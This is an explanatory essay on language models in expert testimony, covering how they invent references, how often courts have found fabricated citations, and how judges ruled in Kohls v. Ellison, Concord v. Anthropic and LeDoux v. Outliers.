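# AI-drafted expert testimony and the reliability of specialist evidence

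## What expert evidence is for and how language models enter it

Expert evidence is opinion from a person with specialist knowledge, given to a court, a government agency or an editor who lacks that knowledge. A pathologist tells a jury how someone died, an economist tells a minister what a change in benefits will cost, and reviewers tell a journal editor whether a paper's method is sound. Ordinary witnesses may generally report only what they saw or heard. The law makes an exception for experts because some questions can't be answered without training. English lawyers usually trace that exception to Folkes v Chadd, a 1782 dispute over the silting of a Norfolk harbour, in which the engineer John Smeaton gave his opinion on the cause.

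Since 2023, some experts have drafted their reports with language models, AI systems such as the one behind ChatGPT that produce text by predicting what comes next. Some of these reports cited articles that do not exist. Others contained calculations that the expert could not explain, or conclusions that somebody had asked for in advance. Judges, civil servants and editors have had to decide how to handle such reports, usually without being able to redo the expert's work.

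### What a judge can check

The difficulty of checking an expert's opinion is much older than computers. A judge who needs a metallurgist to explain a cracked weld lacks the knowledge to test the metallurgist's opinion. Judges therefore rely on signs that usually accompany a sound opinion: the expert's credentials, the literature cited, the reasoning given, and how the expert handles hostile questions. Ministers and editors rely on much the same signs, but without the hostile questions. These signs have been useful because, until recently, they were hard to produce without doing the work.

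An expert's doctorate is now a weaker sign that the expert's report is reliable, because a language model may have drafted it. Brewster, in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, observes that American courts have traditionally let lawyers rely on their experts' opinions without much checking. In Kohls v. Ellison, a federal judge excluded an AI scholar's declaration (a written statement made under penalty of perjury) over invented citations. Brewster thinks that after this case lawyers can no longer infer reliability from a CV. They may have to ask whether the expert used AI and what the expert did to verify the output.

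Citations have lost more of their value as evidence of an expert's work. An expert who cited an obscure paper once had to find it, or at least find someone else who had cited it, so a full bibliography was decent evidence of time spent in the literature. A language model can now supply thirty well-formed references in under a minute, so they need to be checked in two ways. An existence check confirms that a cited source is real and correctly described, and a paralegal can do it with a search engine. A support check confirms that the source says what the expert cites it for. This takes much more work, because someone has to read the source, and in a technical field reading it properly may require expertise that the judge lacks.

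Language models can also supply a report's reasoning. In the bankruptcy of the crypto lender Celsius Network, an expert directed an AI system that wrote a 172-page report within 72 hours. He testified that human authors would have needed over 1,000 hours to write a comprehensive report. Drug and Device Law Blog, a site on product liability law, quotes the court's remark that he spent longer reading the report than generating it. Length, headings and a confident tone used to be some evidence of effort, though never strong evidence of thought. The content can also mislead. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report from the body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, warns that language models reflect errors and biases in their training data, and that these may be harder to identify than invented sources.

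Of the checks on expert evidence, cross-examination is the least weakened by AI drafting, because the witness has to answer without the software. The expert in Matter of Weber, a New York case, could not recall what he had typed into Microsoft's Copilot. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith told a conference of English experts in November 2026 that they could face searching questions if they fail to disclose AI use that influenced their evidence, as Jacqueline So (2026) reported in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*. But cross-examination needs a hearing, and an opponent with the money and knowledge to prepare for it. Judges decide many motions on written declarations alone, and a minister reading a consultant's report has no opposing counsel to question the consultant.

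### Duties and tests

Courts can protect themselves from an opinion they can't evaluate either by putting the expert under a duty or by screening the opinion before anyone relies on it. England and Australia rely mainly on duty, while the United States relies mainly on screening.

In England, the Civil Procedure Rules oblige experts to help the court on matters within their expertise, and this duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. Every expert report must state that its author understands and has complied with this duty, as Solon (2023) notes in *Expert witnesses*, and the expert signs a statement of truth in a prescribed form. Australian courts describe a similar duty in stronger words. Under the expert witness code that the Federal Court and several states share, an expert is not an advocate for a party and has a "paramount duty" to assist the court impartially.

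A party still chooses and pays the expert, and the duty doesn't remove the pressure this creates. The Law Society Gazette, reporting on a 2023 survey of 581 expert witnesses, said solicitors commonly pressed them for a favourable opinion.

American federal courts have no equivalent general duty that overrides the expert's obligations to the client. Each side normally hires its own experts; judges have the power to appoint neutral ones and seldom use it. An expert hired to testify must usually provide a written report "prepared and signed by the witness", a phrase from the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that long predates ChatGPT and has become more interesting since. The main protection, though, is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Since an amendment that took effect in December 2023, the party offering the expert has had to show the judge that, more likely than not:

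- (a) the expert's specialist knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
- (b) the expert had enough facts or data to support the testimony;
- (c) the expert used reliable principles and methods to reach it;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

The amendment added the burden of proof to the text and tightened (d), which had required only that the expert apply the methods reliably. The drafters were responding to judges who had been treating insufficient data and poorly applied methods as matters for the jury.

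The current text of Rule 702 grew out of Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, the 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told federal judges to screen expert evidence for reliability. Under Daubert, a judge considers whether the theory or technique has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its operation, and whether specialists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. In 1999 the Court extended the screening beyond scientists to engineers and other experts whose knowledge comes from practice.

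General acceptance was the entire test under Frye v. United States, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector, and some states, including New York, still apply that test. The difference could matter a lot for AI, because specialists may adopt a tool long before anyone has measured how often it fails. An expert can argue under Frye that widespread use is enough, but a judge applying Daubert has good reason to ask for the error rate.

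The Celsius court applied Rule 702 and found the report unreliable. The expert had not reviewed the underlying material for any cited source and did not know what his team had done to review it. No standards controlled how the AI operated, and the report contained duplicated paragraphs and factual mistakes. The judge could identify these problems without knowing how to value cryptocurrency. Rule 702 is meant to let judges examine how an expert reached an opinion without having to decide whether the opinion is right.

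The Celsius report was excluded, meaning it could not be considered at all. Whether to consider evidence is a question of admissibility, and how much to count it once admitted is a question of weight. In Cornwall Council v M, a 2026 family case in England, an independent social worker had used Copilot to generate a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and an addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and, according to So, could not give the evidence considerable weight. American judges screen evidence more strictly, partly because a jury may be present, and jurors can't easily forget an opinion once they have heard it. An English civil or family judge usually decides the facts alone and can give a poor report less weight, but in both systems someone has to notice the problem before the judge can act on it.

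### How a language model invents a reference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. During training, developers adjust the model until these probabilities fit a very large body of writing, including scientific papers and court judgments.

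Suppose an engineer asks a language model for a study showing that a certain kind of weld cracks under vibration. References have a rigid form, so the answer will very probably begin with a surname, most likely one that often occurs near discussions of welds and metal fatigue. A co-author and a year come next, followed by a title that uses words from the engineer's question, a journal that does publish such articles, and a volume number that roughly fits the year. If the study is famous, its details appear so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is also the true one. If hardly anyone has cited the study, the model may produce a reference with the right form but the wrong details. The model doesn't check a catalogue at any point. It produces true and false references by the same steps, and the false ones are just as fluent and don't look odd.

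Small chances of error also accumulate over the length of a reference. If a reference takes thirty tokens and each has a 95% chance of being right, the whole reference will be right about one time in five (0.95^30 ≈ 0.21). This figure is only an illustration, because real tokens aren't independent. A correct opening makes the rest more likely to be correct, but a wrong surname early on makes a wrong title and journal more likely. A request for a study supporting a claim also makes such a study the natural next thing for the model to write, and only further training makes "I can't find one" a more likely reply.

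This explains why fabricated citations so often contain real parts. A citation is fabricated if its source does not exist or if its authors, title or content are invented. In the copyright case Concord v. Anthropic, an expert's faulty citation referred to a real article but gave a fictitious title and named authors who had never worked together.

Web search and retrieval reduce the problem. The system searches for documents relevant to the question and places passages from them in the model's input, and copying a title from the input is much more reliable than reconstructing one from training. Errors still occur. The system may not search, or it may find nothing useful and the model may produce a reference anyway. A web page may itself contain a false reference, or the model may garble a true one while reformatting it. The model may also cite a real document for something the document does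 not say. Catching that error requires comparing the claim with the document, not just confirming that the document exists.

Lawyers have repeatedly had this problem. In 2026 a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a guest post, quotes the Guardian as understanding that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search. Specialist products do not guarantee accuracy either. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes an April 2026 federal appeal, United States v. Farris, in which counsel admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the publisher of Westlaw. The court warned that a tool from a reputable vendor can still produce errors.

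### How often it happens

The figure lawyers quote most is an error rate of 17% to 33%, from a study of legal research tools with retrieval by Varun Magesh and colleagues. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the study. Magesh's team tested the tools in 2024, and the products have changed a great deal since then. The team counted wrong statements of law and real sources cited for things they don't support, as well as outright inventions. The range is therefore a historical error rate for answers and weak evidence of how many references a 2026 model makes up.

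The more recent evidence, for 2025 and 2026, is a count of court decisions, not a fabrication rate. It comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions where a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on material invented by AI, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fabrications that no court addressed. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth.

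Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and that is probably part of the explanation. The count fell by almost a fifth between the first and third quarters while AI use was spreading, which is hard to explain if the tools had not improved. But courts rule months after a filing, and entries reach the database later still, so the counts for the most recent quarters may rise. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, so the count can't be converted into a rate. A model that has stopped inventing cases may also still misdescribe real ones, an error that opponents are slower to spot.

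Few of its entries are attributed to experts. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted the American entries on 27 July 2026 and found four attributed to experts in 2025 and two in 2026, against 464 attributed to lawyers over the same period. In October, Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries, of which about 20 named neither a lawyer nor a self-represented litigant. Those 20 include judges and prosecutors, so even fewer name only an expert.

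Six cases in nineteen months could mean that experts are careful or, equally, that nobody checks their work. Opposing lawyers routinely check legal citations in databases they already pay for, so they spot an invented case at once. An invented article on stress fractures, in a journal the lawyer has never heard of, is harder to spot. Many disputes also settle before a judge rules on the experts. The database of these cases is designed to capture invented material, so it would not include an expert who let the software form a well-sourced opinion.

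### What experts use AI for

Surveys give a better idea of how common the practice is. Bond Solon, a British firm that trains expert witnesses, surveys them every year. In 2024, 9.31% of 537 respondents said they were using AI in their expert work (Bond Solon, 2024). A year later the figure was 20%, or 106 of 525 (Bond Solon, 2025). *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that Britain has an estimated 31,000 expert witnesses, 7,500 of them regular. The survey therefore reached only a small share of them. Those who responded were volunteers, and 64% had more than ten years in the role. The 20% figure is also more than a year old. The question was loose as well, since some respondents counted a Google search that returned an AI summary, while others presumably do the same thing and answered no.

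The comments are more informative than the percentage. The mildest use was transcription, including dictation and turning recorded interviews into text. Next came editing, with many respondents using ChatGPT or Grammarly to fix grammar or make technical sentences readable for a court. One respondent with dyslexia found that AI helped them submit a more detailed report. Research was the most common purpose. A respondent who used ChatGPT for literature reviews had never caught a false reference but had found several places where it missed subtle differences, the kind of error a support check is meant to catch. Some experts used AI for calculation, either to check a spreadsheet or to produce a result from data they entered. Others used it for drafting, including one who typed bullet points while interviewing parents and had AI turn them into sentences.

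Respondents were keen to say that they stopped short of going beyond drafting and using language models to form their opinions. Among these comments, the expert who came closest used ChatGPT as "a debating board" to challenge opinions they already held.

The Civil Justice Council's interim report sorts these activities by whether they generate substance. It calls spelling, grammar, transcription, accessibility and formatting "administrative uses" and would leave them alone. Guidance that New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (2026) described in March has three grades, low-risk, high-risk and prohibited. Some such line is necessary, because otherwise experts would have to declare even a spellchecker. But the line is less firm than it looks. A language model edits a passage by rewriting it, so an expert who uses one only for administrative tasks can still swear to something untrue. One survey respondent,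 who used ChatGPT only to convert long PDF tables into Word, had to check the results in detail because the software would summarise instead. The law firm Willkie, in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), lists proofreading and formatting citations among the tasks that can introduce misinformation, and formatting is how the false reference got into the Concord declaration.

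### Four ways a report can fail

False sources are the failure that newspapers report, and they are the easiest to prove. They also spread, because an invention in a signed document looks like a source in its own right. The Texas Lawbook describes a fraud case in which, according to the defendants, one expert's report contained fabricated testimony from the agency that runs Medicare, and another expert on the same side then cited that report.

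An unexplained method is a separate fault that even a report with flawless footnotes can have, and it predates chatbots. In litigation over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a federal court in 2022 rejected an expert's analysis that consisted of feeding data into a set of algorithms and clicking "Go", because nobody had shown that the system could produce accurate results. The problem is usually worse with a language model, since the same question can produce different answers on different days. A prompt log, the saved record of what a user asked and what the system answered, lets the other side see what happened but does not establish that the method works.

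Some expert reports fail because somebody settled the conclusion before the analysis began. Experts knew this pressure well before AI, and 27 of the 525 in the 2025 survey named pressure to change a report as their most common complaint about solicitors. A language model will now readily draft an argument for whichever conclusion the user specifies. One solicitor insisted on supplying an expert with an AI-generated draft of the expert's own report. Mr Justice Waksman, a High Court judge, called that "a gross breach of duty on the part of the solicitor", the Law Society Gazette reported. When Bond Solon asked its respondents whether they would accept such an instruction, 71 (14%) said yes. The same worry came before an American jury in the 3M explosion trial, where an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report, as CBS News reported in *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

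The hardest failure to detect is a report containing judgments that the named expert never made. Drug and Device Law Blog argues that invented citations have distracted some courts from this problem, though it says most have recognized it. American law already bars one expert from "parroting" another's opinion, the blog argues, so an expert should not be allowed to repeat a program's output either. It would exclude AI-generated reports unless someone can validate how the model works, which it considers impossible for most language models.

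The first half of that argument is strong. In 2023 a California federal court excluded a report that consisted almost entirely of paragraphs copied from websites without AI, and it is hard to see why pasting from a chatbot should be treated more leniently. But the demand about inner workings goes too far. Experts routinely rely on laboratory instruments and statistical packages whose internals they could not describe, and courts accept this where testing has shown that the results are good. The important question is whether the expert has examined the evidence, considered what would change their mind, and can defend the opinion as their own. In her November speech, Smith similarly described the danger as "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

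A court can seldom tell from an expert report that a language model drafted it. The Celsius expert was discovered because he produced his report so quickly and because of what he admitted under questioning. An expert who spends a week lightly rewording a generated report, checks every reference and deletes the chat will leave far less evidence.

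## Kohls v. Ellison: invented citations in a sworn declaration

In May 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to spread deepfakes intended to sway an election. The statute defines a deepfake as a recording or image so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows something the person depicted really said or did. The original ban applied in the 90 days before an election if that person had not consented. The basic penalty is up to 90 days in prison and a $1,000 fine, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Amendments in 2024 lengthened the pre-election period and required convicted candidates to forfeit their nomination or office.

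Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson challenged the law in September 2024 as a violation of the First Amendment. Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, including a mock campaign advertisement narrated by an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Franson, a Minnesota legislator who had voted for the 2023 law, had shared that video without its parody label. On 11 October they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing the law while the case continued.

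Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, responded on 1 November with declarations from two academics. Jevin West directs a research centre on misinformation at the University of Washington. Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford who runs the Social Media Lab there, charged the state $600 an hour. Both gave background on deepfakes and doubted that counterspeech, meaning true speech in reply to false, could undo the damage. Their doubts mattered because American courts usually prefer counterspeech to a ban.

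### Two articles that nobody could find

In paragraph 21 of his declaration, Hancock described a study in which people who knew about deepfakes still struggled to identify them. He cited "Hwang et al., 2023", and his bibliography gave three authors, a title, a page range in a real journal and a DOI, a permanent identifier for published articles. The plaintiffs' lawyers found unrelated articles on those pages. The DOI led to an error message, and Google Scholar had no match. On 15 November the lawyers moved to exclude the declaration.

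The law professor Eugene Volokh then checked the other references and found a second invented citation, in paragraph 19. He described both on his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, in *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*. Within a week, Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above its search results, was presenting the second article as real, according to the blog's *Androids Dreaming of Electric Sheep* (2024). A lawyer who relied on that summary to check whether the article existed would have been falsely reassured.

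Ellison's office said it learned of the problem from the plaintiffs' motion. It contacted Hancock, who admitted both invented citations and a third error, a real article cited with the wrong authors.

### How the references got in

Hancock explained how he had drafted the text in a second declaration on 27 November, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes at length. He had outlined each section as bullet points in Microsoft Word. For some passages, he pasted the bullets into GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and asked for a short paragraph. In the bullets for paragraphs 19 and 21, he had written "[cite]" as a reminder to add the source later. GPT-4o replaced these reminders with complete references. He pasted the resulting paragraphs into Word and edited the text, by his account extensively, but left the references unchanged.

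Hancock supposed that GPT-4o "must have interpreted my note to myself as a command." His explanation fits how language models produce references, and the prompts, as he remembered them, did not name an article for the model to copy.

The placeholders also explain how an expert missed the false citations. Hancock relied on them to show him which citations he still had to add, which works for missing references but not for false ones. Once GPT-4o had replaced the placeholders, the paragraphs looked finished. He validates citations with reference software for academic articles, but he skipped that step here. His knowledge of the field may even have made him less likely to check. The source he had meant to cite in paragraph 19 was an article he had co-written and had already cited two paragraphs earlier, so he had little reason to look it up, whereas someone new to the subject would have needed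 to open it.

Since AI editing can introduce false references too, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), discussing a later filing, advised finishing it before the final citation check.

But the placeholders explain only two of the three errors in Hancock's declaration. The third arose as he compiled his citation list with GPT-4o and Google Scholar, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024). He told the court that he used such tools for search and analysis as well as drafting. He defended the practice as widespread but did not answer a reporter who asked whether he had used AI in any of at least a dozen earlier cases, according to Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024).

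He also reconstructed his prompts from memory. The bullet he recalled for paragraph 21 concerned people who can't tell real from fake "even after deepfake is revealed". In the declaration, people struggle even when they know that deepfakes exist, which is a different finding. Either Hancock misremembered the bullet, or GPT-4o changed the claim and he didn't notice. The prompt log would probably settle it. The plaintiffs' lawyers noted that ChatGPT stores past conversations and asked the state to have Hancock keep his. The state replied that it had passed the request to Hancock's own lawyer, according to *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law* (2024) by Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the public-interest firm that represented Kohls and Franson. Discovery, when the plaintiffs could have demanded the log, had not begun.

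### The order of 10 January 2025

Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota heard the motions on 17 December and ruled on 10 January. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, she declined to conduct the full Daubert analysis the plaintiffs wanted, because courts decide preliminary injunctions on less formal evidence than they require at trial. She instead assessed each expert's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility", using the Daubert cases as a guide.

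Provinzino allowed West's declaration. The plaintiffs had argued that it was conclusory, contained legal conclusions, and contradicted a book West co-wrote in 2020. Provinzino answered that an expert may educate a court on general principles without applying them to the case, that whether counterspeech works is a question of fact, and that an opinion about AI could reasonably change in four years. She also found that the plaintiffs had quoted the book selectively, omitting a later passage in the same paragraph that supported the opposite reading.

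West and Hancock had written on the same subject for the same side and reached much the same view, so Hancock's opinion was not why Provinzino excluded his declaration. She did not dispute his qualifications, and she believed that he had cited the false sources by mistake. She called his explanation plausible and said she did not fault him for using AI in research. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024), the plaintiffs argued that ChatGPT had drafted the declaration and is not an expert. Provinzino did not adopt that argument, and the case is not a precedent for banning AI drafting.

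She still excluded Hancock's testimony, because citing fake sources in a sworn document "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was particularly troubled that he had taken less care over sworn evidence than over his academic articles.

Ellison had asked to substitute a corrected declaration. The filing deadline had passed, so he needed to show "excusable neglect", and the two sides argued at length over whether a delay of almost four weeks qualified. Provinzino denied the request as moot without deciding that point, because she would not consider Hancock's testimony in any version. Her objection was to the witness, so a quicker correction might not have saved the declaration.

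### The lawyer's duty to inquire

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs, files or later relies on a paper in court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its factual claims have evidentiary support or are likely to have it after further investigation. A judge can sanction both a lawyer who breaks the rule and the lawyer's firm. Provinzino reminded Ellison's lawyers that the Supreme Court has described a lawyer's duty under the rule as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

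The duty is in tension with lawyers' traditional freedom to rely on their experts, for which Brewster cites Coffey v. Healthtrust, a 1993 appeal. Ellison's lawyers had left Hancock to draft the substance and find the literature. Provinzino accepted that they had not known about the false citations, and she imposed no sanction. But she suggested that a reasonable inquiry "may now require" lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI in drafting, and what they did to verify the output. This is advice rather than a holding, though later rulings quote the order.

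Hancock would probably have said yes to the first question, since he was open about using GPT-4o once challenged. The second is less certain to have exposed the errors, because he could honestly have answered that he had reviewed the declaration and edited it heavily. A lawyer would have had to ask whether he had looked up every reference, or have a paralegal check the list. The plaintiffs' lawyers found one of the invented citations within two weeks, so a lawyer's lack of expertise doesn't excuse failing to check that the cited articles exist. It is a better excuse for missing that a real article doesn't support the claim.

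Under the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, a lawyer who learns that material evidence they offered is false must take reasonable steps to correct it, which may include telling the court. Ellison's office disclosed the errors twelve days after the plaintiffs' motion. It did not withdraw the original declaration, which the plaintiffs called bad faith. The state did tell the court that it would not object to excluding the original if the judge refused the corrected version, and Provinzino praised its candour.

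### The injunction and the appeal

Provinzino denied the injunction on the same day, for reasons unrelated to either expert. She held that Kohls had no standing to sue, because he labelled his videos as parody and the statute covers only deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe. Franson had standing, but she had voted for the law and waited more than 16 months after its enactment to seek an injunction, which undercut her claim that she would suffer irreparable harm without one. Provinzino therefore did not reach the First Amendment question, the only one to which Hancock's opinion was relevant. In a footnote, she called the state's expert opinions "largely irrelevant" to the result.

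Excluding Hancock's declaration therefore did not hurt Minnesota on the motion. West's evidence gave the plaintiffs some help. The state had argued that nobody could mistake the video Franson shared for the real Harris. Provinzino quoted West's statement that users often can't tell whether deepfakes are real, and found that Franson had standing.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed on 9 February 2026. Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, agreed on standing, relying partly on the same statement by West, and found no abuse of discretion in the ruling on delay. The court declined to give the guidance the plaintiffs had hoped for on the constitutional question. It did not discuss Hancock. The plaintiffs had won the motion concerning him and had no reason to appeal it, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning in that ruling. The Eighth Circuit later refused a rehearing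 without giving reasons, as MediaPost reported in *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The case was then on hold for possible coordination with a similar challenge by the social media company X Corp., according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's running page on the case.

Provinzino's exclusion applied only to the injunction motion, so the state could in theory offer Hancock again when the court reaches the merits, but it might not want to. *Court Denies Preliminary Injunction Against Minnesota's Anti-"Deepfakes" Law* (2025), a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that opponents will quote the credibility finding against Hancock in every future case.

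### Whether a false citation discredits a sound opinion

Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Acknowledgment of AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert’s Declaration* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Hancock says he stands by every claim in the declaration and that recent research supports all of them. If he was right, there is a good case for letting him fix the references, because an error in a footnote doesn't change whether a claim about deepfakes is true. The state argued that the correction did not change the substance and that courts let experts revise their reports. There was no jury to mislead, and Provinzino could have read the corrected version and given it less weight.

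Her own order partly supports this view. In defending West, she quoted an Eighth Circuit rule that the factual basis of an expert's opinion normally affects its credibility, not its admissibility. Rule 11 also leaves room for correction, because a party that wants sanctions must first give its opponent 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Within 12 days, Minnesota asked to correct the declaration.

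The plaintiffs looked up the replacement source for paragraph 19, where Hancock had said that deepfake videos are more likely to be believed than false text. The source was the editorial he had co-written. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute brief, the editorial reports that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video, and says only that deepfakes have "the potential" for a greater impact. The finding about detection counts less against Hancock's claim than it seems to, because studies of whether people can spot a liar don't measure whether they believe a fabricated video. Hancock cited a passage which, by his account, indicates that misleading audiovisual material "may be more likely to be trusted" than words, but that is still more cautious than what he swore to. On this evidence, the new source exists but only partly supports his claim.

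Provinzino did not address any of this. She thought the false citations were disqualifying even if every proposition was accurate, and her first reason was the oath. When a judge decides a motion on paper, the signature under penalty of perjury is supposed to make up for some of the missing cross-examination. Eric Goldman's blog raises the question of whether experts are ever prosecuted for perjury. The charge would not have fit Hancock anyway, since perjury requires a deliberate falsehood and the judge found an innocent mistake. That arguably supports her reasoning, because if the oath is to demand care as well as honesty, courts need some consequence for carelessness, and criminal law doesn't supply one.

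She also pointed to the cost to the plaintiffs, who had to discover the invented citations, move to exclude the declaration and then oppose its replacement during an urgent constitutional dispute. This is the weakest of her reasons, because a court can order the responsible party to pay the wasted costs.

Deterrence is a stronger reason. If a party may replace a false source with a real one whenever its opponent catches it, the party risks almost nothing by leaving the checking to its opponent, and any false source that goes unnoticed helps its case. Provinzino wrote that experts should face the same consequences as lawyers who cite invented cases. The argument for firmness is, if anything, better for experts, because judges are less able to evaluate their sources. But exclusion punishes the client for the expert's mistake. Hancock's full explanation also earned him praise but no better result,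 which may discourage the next expert from being as open.

The hardest question is how far the false references discredit the rest of the declaration. The plaintiffs thought they tainted all of it, since a specialist who had reviewed the text closely would have noticed unfamiliar articles in his own field. Hancock insisted that GPT-4o had inserted references in only two places. Volokh's search partly supports him, because it found only one invented source beyond the one the plaintiffs had found. But Volokh was checking whether the sources existed, not whether they supported Hancock's claims. Hancock had also used GPT-4o to summarize articles, and said only that he was already familiar with "many" of them. A judge who can't assess the research has to assume that the expert has read it, and Provinzino no longer had grounds to assume that Hancock had.

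Excluding the declaration was reasonable on an injunction motion, with no access to the prompt log and a second expert covering the same ground. Exclusion would be harder to defend at a trial where a party's case depended on one expert and the other side had months to question him. The judge there could admit a corrected report if the expert handed over the log and answered questions about each source, and his own side paid for the extra work.

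## Concord v. Anthropic and LeDoux v. Outliers: similar errors, different outcomes

Four months after Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration, a federal court in California had to decide what to do about a false reference to a real article. In Concord Music Group v. Anthropic, music publishers accuse Anthropic of using their song lyrics without permission to train its language model, Claude. The court had ordered the company to hand over a statistically significant sample of users' prompts and Claude's answers, and the two sides disagreed about its size. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, defended the company's figure in the *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic’s Sampling Proposal* (2025).

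The disagreement came down to the margin of error. Prompts about lyrics are rare, and the agreed figures put them at about six in every 100,000, so a small sample might contain none. For rare events, statisticians often express the margin as a fraction of the rate they are estimating. The sample then needs to be about

n = z²(1 − p) / (ε²p)

where p is the expected rate, ε is the relative margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Anthropic wanted a margin of 25%, which gives about 1 million records. The publishers wanted 5%, which gives about 25.6 million.

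### A real article under a false title

In paragraph 9, Chen cited an article in The American Statistician to help support her margin of error. At a hearing on 13 May 2025, the publishers' lawyer called the study fictitious and asked the judge to sanction Anthropic's lawyers, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* (2025).

One of those lawyers, Dukanovic (2025), explained under oath two days later in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that a colleague at the law firm Latham & Watkins had found the article through Google, as possible extra support for Chen's testimony. Dukanovic then gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. It also changed the title of a second source and added a word to the name of the company behind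 a third.

The firm's lawyers opened the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's claim, and corrected the volume and page numbers. They didn't notice that the title and authors were wrong, although this was easier to check than whether the article supported the claim. A lawyer who opens an article to check a claim may never look back at the title in the footnote. The article recommends a relative margin of between 10% and 50% for rare events, which supports the 25% Chen had proposed.

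### What the judge struck and what she kept

The publishers wanted the whole declaration struck and cited Kohls in Concord Music's *Publishers’ Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025). Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused on 23 May. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), she called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but distinguished Kohls because the article existed, the link worked and a person had found it. She doubted that a manual check could have missed a completely different title. She also noted that nobody had complied with a standing order requiring Anthropic's lead trial lawyer to verify the content personally and certify having done so.

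Van Keulen struck only paragraph 9, which made little difference to the evidence before her. Chen had testified at the hearing that any margin from 10% to 50% was acceptable, and the publishers' own expert accepted 5% to 25%. Van Keulen chose a margin of about 11.3%, where the two ranges overlapped, and ordered a sample of 5 million records. That is five times the sample Anthropic's margin implied and a fifth of the sample the publishers' margin implied. But she said that the false citation undermined the credibility of the written declaration and was a factor in her conclusion. It may have moved the margin towards the publishers' end of the range, but she also weighed the burden on Anthropic and the needs of the case, so it is unclear how much the error affected the result.

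### Lawyers who help write expert reports

Van Keulen did not object to the lawyers finding a source for Chen and formatting her references. Under the committee notes to the US federal rules, lawyers may help experts prepare their reports, as long as the report reflects the testimony the witness will give and the witness signs it. Since 2010 the rules have also protected draft reports and most messages between lawyers and their experts from disclosure, so an opponent rarely learns who wrote which paragraph.

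Prompts may be equally hard to obtain when a lawyer uses the language model. In the same order, van Keulen refused to make the publishers disclose every prompt their lawyers had used to investigate Claude. She treated these prompts as attorney work product, which opponents usually can't see, though she left room for narrower requests. A lawyer who drafted part of an expert's report with a chatbot could argue similarly for keeping the prompt log private.

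In LeDoux v. Outliers, the false citations revealed the lawyer's involvement. Joann LeDoux, a nurse officer in the US Army, sued the companies behind supplements sold as improving cognition. According to a guest post for defence lawyers by Kim (2026), she alleged that the supplements contained amphetamines, which made her fail a military drug test and led to a court-martial that ended her career. The case, which some reports spell "Ledoux" or "LeDouxx", went to Judge Tiffany Cartwright in Tacoma, Washington.

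The defence lawyers compiled tables of the false citations they had found in each filing. On 4 February 2026 Cartwright ordered LeDoux's lawyer to explain them. Her order, *LeDoux v. Outliers, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026), lists a reworded statute, a precedent that does not exist and more than a dozen invented quotations from LeDoux's own expert evidence. A report by one expert, James Kababick, contained ten faulty citations. At least one resembled Chen's, referring to a real article on telling apart drug isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement) but garbling the end of the title and giving the wrong author, journal and year.

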